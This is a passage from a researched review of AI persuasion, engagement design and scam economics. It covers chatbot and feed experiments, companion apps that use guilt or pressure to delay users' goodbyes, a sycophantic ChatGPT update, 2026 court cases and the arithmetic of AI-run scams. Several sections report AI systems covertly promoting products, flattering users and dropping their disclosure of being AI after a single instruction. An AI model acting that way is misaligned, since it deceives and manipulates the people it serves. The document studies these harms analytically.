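Gemini had its largest advantage over the cards in finance and its smallest in health. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews. Gemini given tactics changed more minds about supplements (55%) than about policy (49%), so its smaller advantage in health is partly due to the stronger cards.

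Behaviour changed much less than opinions did. The increase in people committing money was statistically significant only in finance, and they invested in whichever strategy they had chosen, not necessarily Gemini's. The comparison with cards also can't separate the effects of manipulation from the ordinary benefits of conversation, because a neutral chatbot that answered questions about the funds might have changed some minds too.

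As in Sabour's experiment, manipulative tactics added little. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions had similar effects. The clearest exception was health, where Gemini changed more minds with the tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, but this may be because Gemini tried them on people who were already resisting.

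Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing opinion but more likely to sign a petition, seek advice or give money. A test of opinions alone could therefore miss people who comply without being convinced.

### Advertising in a chatbot's answers

Companies can use chatbots with hidden aims to sell products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help, and some of the books were sponsored. Many more people chose a sponsored book when the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books than when the books were simply among the options. When the researchers also told it to conceal the promotion, people chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, substantially less than when it promoted the books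 without hiding that it was doing so. This may be because a chatbot can't push as hard when it has to avoid suspicion.

Afterwards, participants could keep the book or take a $1 bonus. Those whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. The chatbot may have interested them in books they would enjoy, in which case it did them little harm. Steering someone to an equally good book is much less harmful than steering them to a tracker with a hidden subscription, although the seller profits in both cases.

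### Whether labels and warnings help

Telling people they are talking to an AI often fails to protect them. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 in Salvi's experiment recognised it. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's side than those who thought it was human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed it was one because its arguments were good.

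Warning people about a chatbot's aim gives them more useful information, but it also had limited success. In the bookshop experiment, more than half of the people who knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products still chose one of those products. Rahman's participants noticed the tailoring and felt its influence, but it still changed their rankings.

Wei and colleagues told participants about the heart-rate measurements halfway through the session. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the ratings advantage that came with the measurements fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. But there was no clear sign that their opinions had become harder to change. The warning always came before the last two conversations, so participants may have been getting tired of arguing. A study of 24 people could also easily miss a change in their resistance.

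People can learn from a general warning why a chatbot might mislead them, but not what it has left out. Someone who knows that a shopping assistant earns commission still has to find the better tracker it didn't mention. Learning the correct answers made Jones's students much warier, so checking the advice may protect people better than a label does.

Labels may be more useful outside the laboratory, where people are freer to leave. Paid participants usually have to stay and hear the chatbot's arguments, whereas customers in the 2019 loan experiment could end the conversation as soon as they heard the disclosure. Disclosure cut sales sharply in that experiment.

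## Observations of feeds, games and companion apps in use

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments promoted an opinion or a product, but many companies mainly need their users to stay, whatever they believe. A social network sells more advertisements the longer people use it, and a companion app earns more when subscribers keep coming back. Casinos were adjusting their machines to keep people playing decades before anyone trained a chatbot to keep its users.

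### Slot machines and "time on device"

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among slot machine designers and gamblers in Las Vegas. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) describes an industry that wanted people to play faster, bet more and spend more "time on device", its term for time at the machine. Replacing the handle with a button raised the rate of play from about 300 games an hour to 600.

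Newer machines also let people bet on nine lines at once, with up to five coins on each. Someone who bets 45 nickels (five-cent coins) 600 times an hour stakes $1,350, compared with $75 for someone who bets five nickels 300 times. If both machines keep 5% of the stakes, the expected loss is $67.50 an hour instead of $3.75.

Slot machine players may not notice their losses, because a bet on many lines often wins something. A player who stakes 25 coins and gets 15 back has lost ten, but still hears the sounds of a win. One designer told Schüll that "positive reinforcement hides loss". The gambling industry also applied the psychologist B. F. Skinner's principles of learning by making rewards unpredictable in size and timing.

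Designers combined this understanding with data from the machines, which recorded how fast each person played, how long they stayed, what they won and lost, and how many drinks they had. Manufacturers offered frequent small wins to people who made small bets and rarer large wins to people who made big ones. One company's video poker machines dealt faster to people who pressed the buttons faster. Some players still found the dealing too slow, so the company sped it up again.

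These designers could often explain why their methods worked, which fits the idea that successful exploiters understand people. But they had a motive to exaggerate their skill, and Schüll didn't measure how much each feature lengthened play. They also needed little psychological insight to see that pressing a button is quicker than pulling a handle.

Heavy gamblers wanted much of what the designers gave them. They described a trance they called "the zone", and some blocked off neighbouring machines so that nobody would interrupt it. In *Addiction by Design*, Schüll also examines the debate over whether the addiction comes from the gambler, the machine or the two together. Uninterrupted play may be what a gambler wants in the moment and still leave them unable to pay the rent.

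Michigan Public (2026) reports that Schüll has since compared these machines with social media. The comparison works better for the time people lose than for the money, because feeds don't require users to bet money.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with a chronological feed. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

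Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. The largest difference was in the anger of political tweets, which was 0.75 standard deviations higher than in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological one.

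For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see others like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18). Even so, Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

The researchers then re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger, sadness and anxiety, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Readers had mostly removed attacks on their own side and tweets by the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

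The audit covered a single period in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit can't show whether the angrier feed had a lasting effect on anyone. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months.

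### How ranking by clicks can exploit a weakness

A feed that ranks posts by replies can exploit a user's short temper without representing it, just as the widowed user's feed exploited loneliness. If an insulting post is more likely to get a reply than an informative one, the program puts the insult first. The user may argue over it for half an hour and later wish they had never seen it, but the program records only the replies, which help the insult rank higher.

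For most posts this does little harm, because people usually click on things they want. It does more harm when impulse and considered judgement differ, as they may for someone who is trying to give up gambling. A ranking can please users on average and still be bad for some of them, much as the chatbot trained on simulated users gave good advice to 98% of them but not to the rest.

A gap between what people click on and what they say they want doesn't prove that a feed is exploiting them. People may tell a researcher they want less gossip because that sounds respectable, but still enjoy reading it. Neither clicks nor a survey directly measures whether the feed's ranking left them worse off. Asking them again a week later might come closer.

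### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these conversations longer. The chatbot was GPT-J, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

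Chai trained a second model on records of users' conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The app then sent the highest-scoring of four drafts, much as Hackenburg's team later did to select persuasive replies. Chai didn't need people to rate the replies, because the records already showed whether the user had written back.

According to the paper, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day comparison, the company also tried a model that predicted whether users would press a button to ask for a different reply.

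| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% increase might mean that 13 users in 100 returned instead of 10. The model that lengthened conversations most increased the return rate least. Users press the button to reject a reply they think is poor, so avoiding such replies probably left them more satisfied. A company that wants to keep its customers has some reason not to maximise the number of messages they send in the short term.

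That is only mildly reassuring, because people also return to slot machines that harm them. Irvine and colleagues didn't report which kinds of reply the program tended to select or whether lonely users responded differently. The published paper still has "X%" in place of several results, which is a reason for some caution about its exact figures.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the company can learn when it is about to lose their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined records from three chatbots and found goodbyes in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

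The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the characters' replies.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or a similar tactic to delay the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

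No real user sent these farewells, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as people did in the earlier records, such replies would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

To measure the tactics' effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with the same manipulative replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

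| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Negative reactions among those who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | Not measured | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
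| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The paper's reported increase of "up to 14×" comes from this comparison, though the extra time was only 82 seconds. In another experiment, the tactic worked equally well after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

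Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, and anger led some people to write back after other replies, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the character had just grabbed them by the arm.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care", ended the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. A harmless question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept some people talking. The comparison would need to include such a question to separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary conversation.

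Clinging to users also seems to be bad for business. People were much more inclined to leave the app for good after replies in which the companion claimed to need them or grabbed their arm. The hint did not have this effect, so a company that tested for both time spent in the app and complaints would probably drop the other tactics and keep the hint, which users were least likely to object to. But these ratings concerned an imaginary app, and people who say they would leave don't always do so.

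### The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. In its earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

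OpenAI's checks before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is some of the best evidence that rewarding approval can cause problems outside simulations, because the company examined its own training and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. But this wasn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish results for a version without the new reward. It also called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. Many users noticed the flattery within days, but a model that flattered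 only the most dependent 2% might have lasted much longer.

### What courts found in 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury also found that this had harmed the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, and that the companies had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It awarded her $6 million. The jurors were not unanimous.

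The finding is narrower than much of the publicity suggested. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. They pointed to endless feeds, automatic playback and notifications. The jurors were told to ignore the content she saw, because American law protects platforms from liability for what users post. They therefore did not decide whether a ranking program had learned to exploit her in particular.

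Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of one minute a day. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and AP (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

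Internal documents shown to the jury are better evidence of what Meta wanted than of what its products did. One said that the company had to attract children before their teens if it wanted to win teenagers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). (The case was civil, so the jury found nobody guilty of a crime.)

New Mexico also won a case against Meta. Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* reports that a jury imposed a $375 million penalty and that the judge added $567 million and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for users under 18. The case was partly about child sexual exploitation, so the penalties don't measure the harm from engagement design alone.

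Most of the other claims remain allegations. Dozens of states accused Meta of deliberately addicting children, but Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion before the main trial reached a verdict. Snap settled a case brought by two teenagers in November, and *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) lists no second verdict among the personal cases chosen for trial. Settlements can also keep executives from testifying and internal documents from becoming public, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Researchers therefore lose some evidence that might have shown how the products worked.

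### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission objected to a feed that keeps recommending videos similar to ones people have watched or liked, including videos about weight loss or mental health struggles. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments.

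TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the European Commission thinks it may not be enough. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission concluded that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's wish to see less of something. If so, TikTok has evidence of what some users want and still recommends what holds their attention. Someone with an eating disorder who watches a weight-loss video in distress would give the algorithm much the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

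The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and to stop using viewing time for recommendations. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. In February, TikTok had also rejected preliminary findings that endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

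The campaigning organisation Amnesty International had reached similar conclusions. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes two Amnesty studies which found that TikTok's feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal material. Parents and young people also told Amnesty that the feed had worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm. Their accounts can show how someone experienced the feed, but not how the same teenager would have fared without it.

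### Causing harm or attracting people at risk

Suppose 20% of an app's heaviest users are depressed, compared with 10% of other people. The app may have made them depressed, or depressed people may have used it more because they were lonely and awake at night. Both could be true, with heavy use and depression each making the other worse. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

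Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that YouTube users often reached extreme political videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. Some users had evidently gone looking for the videos. But subscriptions aren't fully independent of the recommendation algorithm, since people may subscribe to channels it once recommended.

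Random assignment solves much of this problem, but the experiments on engagement mostly did not measure harm. Chai counted messages and returning users. De Freitas and colleagues measured a few extra minutes of use and people's reactions, among adults who had agreed to take part. To measure harm, researchers would need to give some regular users a version without the suspect feature for several months, then compare their sleep, mood and spending with other users'. They would also need enough vulnerable participants to report that group's results separately.

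The experiment would also have to measure benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness. A lonely person might be better off with an app that uses guilt trips than with nobody to talk to, but worse off than with the same app without them.

A product that attracts people already at risk can still exploit them, just as the scammers on the bereavement charity's page exploited grief they had not caused. For a feed or companion app, the important comparison is between how a person does with it and how the same person would do with a version that didn't profit from their weakness.

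### Whether companies designed the tactics

It is also hard to tell where a tactic came from. Slot machine designers told Schüll what they were trying to do, and OpenAI traced its chatbot's flattery partly to a reward used in training, but De Freitas and colleagues don't know why companion apps delay goodbyes. Developers may have instructed the apps to do it, training on engagement may have favoured such replies, or the models may have learned them from stories in which people beg their lovers to stay.

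The mix of tactics is weak evidence that the apps did not learn purely from what keeps customers. If they had, many replies should have hinted at something more to say, because that tactic held people longest and annoyed them least. But only 16% of the manipulative replies used it, while 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon and 13% used physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm, which seems more typical of romantic fiction than of a carefully tested sales technique.

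Chai offers another reason to doubt that engagement training fully explains manipulative goodbyes. In 2023, Chai reported rewarding its chatbot for longer conversations, yet in De Freitas's audit it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. Chai had also given its 2023 chatbot extra training on novels, because training on ordinary conversations made it dull. However, Chai may have changed its model or its rewards before the audit, and differences between the apps' characters could also have affected the result.

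A company could test whether engagement training makes a companion character beg users to stay. It would give the models from before and after that training the same character and instructions, then say goodbye to both a few thousand times. If the earlier version begged just as often, engagement training was not the cause. Outsiders can test only the finished app, so they would need the company's earlier models and instructions to make the comparison.

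## Arguments from cost, reach and punishment

A program no cleverer than a good con artist could still make exploitation worse. If it does the same work for less money, its operator can afford to pursue people a human scammer would have ignored. How many more people depends largely on the cost of a failed attempt. Cormac Herley, a computer security researcher at Microsoft, set out the arithmetic in a 2012 analysis of scam emails.

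### Why scammers send implausible letters

In a well-known email scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for money to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites a website that catalogues these emails, of which 51% said the money was in Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country. By then the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Since the scammers were making up the story, they could easily have chosen a different country, such as Switzerland.

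Herley's explanation is that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Many people who reply will see through the scam before they pay, after wasting the scammer's time. An absurd email puts most of these people off at the start, and the few who answer it are unusually likely to pay.

In his model, d is the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, G is the net gain from each of them, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. Pursuing everyone makes money only if

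d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C / (G + C).

If G is $2,000 and C is $20, about one person in 100 must be exploitable. If C falls to $0.20, one in 10,000 is enough.

The cost of failure also determines which letter is better. Suppose 10,000 people reply to a plausible letter and 60 eventually pay, while 1,000 reply to an absurd one and 30 pay.

| Letter | Profit if each failure costs $20 | Profit if each failure costs $0.20 |
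|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −$78,800 | $118,012 |
| Absurd | $40,600 | $59,806 |

The absurd letter loses half the victims, but it is the only one that makes money when failed attempts are expensive. If failed attempts are cheap, the plausible letter earns about twice as much. Scammers with cheap AI would therefore have less reason to put sensible people off, and a ridiculous story would become a less reliable warning sign.

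Herley has no evidence from scammers about why they mention Nigeria. Postal scammers often copied earlier letters, and email scammers may have done the same without considering the time they would waste on people who reply but never pay. Copying would still fit the model, because scammers could have kept whichever letters made money. Herley thinks they are more likely to find a good strategy by trial and error than by analysis.

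### Who becomes worth pursuing

When each attempt costs less, manipulators can profit from rarer weaknesses. Suppose a scam works on one person in 5,000 and takes $2,000 from each victim. A scammer who tries it on 100,000 people will gain $40,000 from 20 victims. The attempts would cost $2 million at $20 each, but $20,000 at 20 cents each. People with rare weaknesses used to be fairly safe because finding them cost more than a scammer could take from them.

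Lower costs also make poorer people worth pursuing. If one person in 100 is exploitable, a scammer profits only if the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. That threshold is $1,980 when a failure costs $20 and $19.80 when it costs 20 cents. The scam compounds drop people with little money because weeks of chat take too much labour, but a syndicate with cheap enough AI could keep talking to them.

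Most scammers choose their targets, so Herley also models how well they choose. The scammer scores each person on things like address and occupation, and pursues everyone above a cut-off. In his main example, a randomly chosen exploitable person scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploitable one 90% of the time. If one person in 100 is exploitable and a success gains nine times what a failure costs, then at the most profitable cut-off the scammer pursues 34% of the exploitable people and 1.3% of everyone else. The other exploitable people escape because a lower cut-off would add failures that cost more than the extra successes gained.

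If the cost of a failure falls to an eleventh of what it was and the scammer's judgement stays the same, the best cut-off on Herley's curve catches about 82% of the exploitable people and 18% of the rest. In a city of a million people, the lower cost alone raises the number of victims from 3,400 to about 8,200, and the number of other people the scammer bothers from about 13,000 to 180,000.

Low costs also help a scammer survive bad luck. A scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 tries, and the chance of finding no victim is practically zero.

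Herley thought that scammers looking for very rare victims would need many examples of victims to learn how to recognise one, but couldn't find those examples until they had learned. He concluded that some scams would never be worth running, even if many people were vulnerable to them. This protects people less when attempts are cheap, because a scammer can then afford to fail many times while collecting examples.

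One defence Herley suggests is to send scammers fake victims who waste their time. If each decoy cost a human scammer $20 in labour but cost a program only 20 cents, defenders would need 100 times as many decoys to do the same financial damage to the program. Defenders could automate their decoys too, so this defence might still work if the decoys were cheap enough.

### Whether AI is cheaper than coerced labour

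In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley separates attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of targets from those that take effort for each one. An email scam is the first kind until somebody replies, and then the scammer has to manipulate that person slowly and individually. Language models could make this second stage nearly as cheap to expand as the first.

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said this wasn't happening yet because trafficked workers cost less than AI. The interviews ended in 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparison since, but rough figures show how easily AI could become cheaper. Suppose a compound spends $600 a month on a worker who keeps up 30 conversations, or $20 per conversation. Suppose also that a program would write 50 replies a day in each conversation and process 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words by which AI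 companies usually charge) for each reply. Each conversation would then use 7.5 million tokens a month, which would cost $22.50 at $3 per million tokens and $2.25 at 30 cents per million.

With these invented but not outlandish figures, the worker is slightly cheaper than the AI at the first price and much more expensive at the second. The insiders may well have been right in 2025, but relying on their answer at the end of 2026 would be unwise. A comparison of wages and AI fees also leaves out other drawbacks of compounds, such as the risk that a police raid will shut down the whole building.

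AI doesn't reduce every cost. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media profile. If a $100 profile lasts for 50 conversations before the platform blocks it, that adds $2 to the cost of each. A failed conversation that would otherwise cost 20 cents then costs $2.20, and about one person in 900 must be exploitable instead of one in 10,000. Platforms could therefore do a lot of good by making fake accounts more expensive, even without identifying which messages an AI wrote.

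The number of senior operators is another limit, because syndicates still want people to handle the final extraction. If AI brought them ten times as many trusting victims, they would have to train more senior staff or choose only the richest victims. Criminals also have to turn what they steal into money they can keep. Herley pointed out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, and argued that criminals could make much less money from cybercrime than people assumed. Cryptocurrency has made this argument look dated. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

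### The case for expecting escalation

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that a shortage of personal attention is what mainly limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do, but a campaign can't befriend every voter. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours with each user, so it might have a large influence on a population even if it was no more persuasive than a person.

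Barnes also expected persuasion to be easy to train, because developers can ask people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. Hackenburg and colleagues later improved a small model's persuasiveness with about 56,000 conversations, less than 0.2% of that. But self-reported opinions predict poorly what people will do months later, and Barnes acknowledges that lasting changes in behaviour are harder to measure.

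Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, add that programs don't get tired or worry about their reputations, and that they can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. They can also learn from everyone they talk to. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see that patient again for months, whereas a program could check in as often as proved useful and adjust its message according to what had worked on its other patients.

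Scam compounds already share successful scripts, so a program's main advantage in learning would be speed. Its ability to keep a conversation going may matter more. Burtell and Woodside cite a company study in which users of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Xiaoice's developers designed it to maximise that number, and long conversations aren't necessarily persuasive, but a scammer has to keep someone talking before any other tactic can work.

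Memory could help a scammer avoid mistakes, even though it didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot in Akbulut's five-day experiment. A worker keeping up 30 conversations can ruin one by forgetting that a target's husband is dead, a mistake that a program with a good record of the chat is less likely to make.

Small advantages can also compound. If a program were 10% better than a worker at getting replies, 10% better at winning trust and 10% better at obtaining payment, it would find 33% more victims among the same number of people.

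Barnes gave rough odds for three stronger possibilities, each defined by its effect on half of the people who tried the AI. In the first, people would talk to an AI they knew might be lying and still trust it above other sources for at least a few days. In the second, people would bond with an AI companion over several months, and it would sway their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In the third, people would rely on an assistant more than their friends for advice on questions they couldn't check, and would let it filter their news.

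Barnes estimated the chance that a $100 million effort could achieve each result at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. The estimates were 15% for the first and 30% for each of the others, and Barnes called them very made-up numbers. None of the experiments on chatbots has tested these possibilities directly. Most gave people a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, which is a poor test of what a companion chatbot could do in a year.

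### Reasons to expect less

People have limited time, so a thousand programs can't each spend two months of evenings with the same widow. Herley also notes that competition between criminals lowers their returns. Both constraints limit how much money scammers can make in total, but they don't protect the widow, who may lose her savings to the first program that reaches her. They also do little to protect people whom no scammer could previously afford to contact.

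Persuasion also fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they asked people about the same policies five to ten months later. Barnes had already suggested that a persuader only has to get people to trust it and come back before the effect wears off. That would be fairly easy for an app someone opens every night but hard for a political advertisement.

Rival persuaders may cancel each other out in politics, but competition between companion apps could increase manipulation. If one app keeps users longer by hinting that it has something more to say, its competitors will be tempted to copy it. In fraud, a program that worked for the potential victim would be a useful rival to the scammer. Barnes proposes that people use AI to filter out manipulative messages, but when Gressel and colleagues tried three popular safety filters on romance scam conversations, the filters detected none of them.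 Most of the messages looked like ordinary friendliness, so a filter might do better if it examined the whole relationship, particularly once the new friend began to talk about investments.

Burtell and Woodside suggest that people may distrust AI because it is unfamiliar, has no body language and can't honestly claim first-hand experience. The experiments only partly support this. People grew warier of an AI when they could tell it had misled them, but not when they received no feedback. A scammer can also avoid distrust of AI by claiming to be human. If people respond by ignoring all strangers, they will be safer from scams but also miss messages from people who might have become friends.

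There may also be a limit to how persuasive anyone can be. Barnes argues that our ancestors would have gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to control people. There is some historical evidence for this. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, seems to have achieved little, although Barnes doubts that it was well run. Canvassing has small effects at best, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017.

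The evolutionary argument is strongest for brief meetings with strangers people have no reason to trust. It is less reassuring about a companion who has been kind for months, because people had to trust someone to live in groups. Defences that evolved against other humans may also fail against a program that can keep trying indefinitely and invent convincing evidence in seconds. The figure for party switching is weak evidence, because two effective campaigns for opposing sides could cancel each other out, leaving most voters with the same party.

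Barnes considers what the most charismatic people can do, given plenty of time and information about their target, to be a lower bound on what is possible. Hackenburg's slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, which fits the idea that there is a limit on how persuasive short messages can be. The tie doesn't show how far an AI could go at full speed and with more time, or with someone who already trusted it.

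A ceiling on persuasion wouldn't undermine Herley's arithmetic, which doesn't depend on better persuasion. The ceiling matters more for wealthy, cautious targets, whom scammers can already afford to pursue but often fail to convince.

### What holds exploiters back

How likely a fraud is may depend on who would have to carry it out. The table compares four kinds of exploiter, and its ratings are rough judgements.

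| Exploiter | Conscience | Fatigue | Reputation | Fear of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone con artist | Usually weak | Strong | Weak, if they can move on | Moderate |
| Compound with human workers | Weak, because workers can't safely refuse | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Syndicate using AI | Only the model's safety training | None | Weak | Weaker, with no compound to raid |
| Company with a feed or companion app | Depends on staff noticing the harm | None | Strong, if users notice | Weak, but fines and lawsuits matter |

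Guilt restrains workers less in a compound than elsewhere, because managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. Even so, workers are a risk to a syndicate because they can escape and talk, as many did to Gressel and colleagues. Replacing the workers with a program would leave far fewer witnesses.

Safety training can give a model something like scruples, but the model still can't reliably recognise a scam. Gressel and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose developers had trained them to admit to being AI. A single instruction to keep up a realistic, human-like conversation without revealing that they were AI overrode that training. These models are old, and GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to push a company's sales goal suggests that developers can do better. But a request to befriend somebody is usually harmless, so a model that refused all such requests would be of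 little use to honest people.

Reputation restrains companies more than it restrains criminals. OpenAI, for example, quickly withdrew an update that flattered users. But a company has less to fear from manipulation that its users enjoy or never discover, and a program trained to avoid complaints will tend to learn that kind.

Few scammers have much reason to fear arrest. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than one in 2,000 (0.05%) of the people behind romance scams. The figure must be rough, since nobody knows how many scammers there are. If it is about right, a punishment as bad as losing $1 million would have an expected cost of only $500, less than the profit from one victim in the examples above. Doubling either the punishment or the chance of being caught would raise this to $1,000, which is still a small deterrent.

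Companies are easier to find than individual manipulators and have more to lose. Burtell and Woodside argued in 2023 that companies would hesitate to release deceptive AI if people could successfully sue over it, but they knew of no major case that had succeeded. The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube were about the design of social media, so they don't settle who is liable when a chatbot deceives someone. Burtell and Woodside also pointed out that American regulators ignore obvious boasting, such as calling something the best product ever. Customers discount such claims in an advertisement, but they might believe them from an assistant they have trusted for years.

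### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

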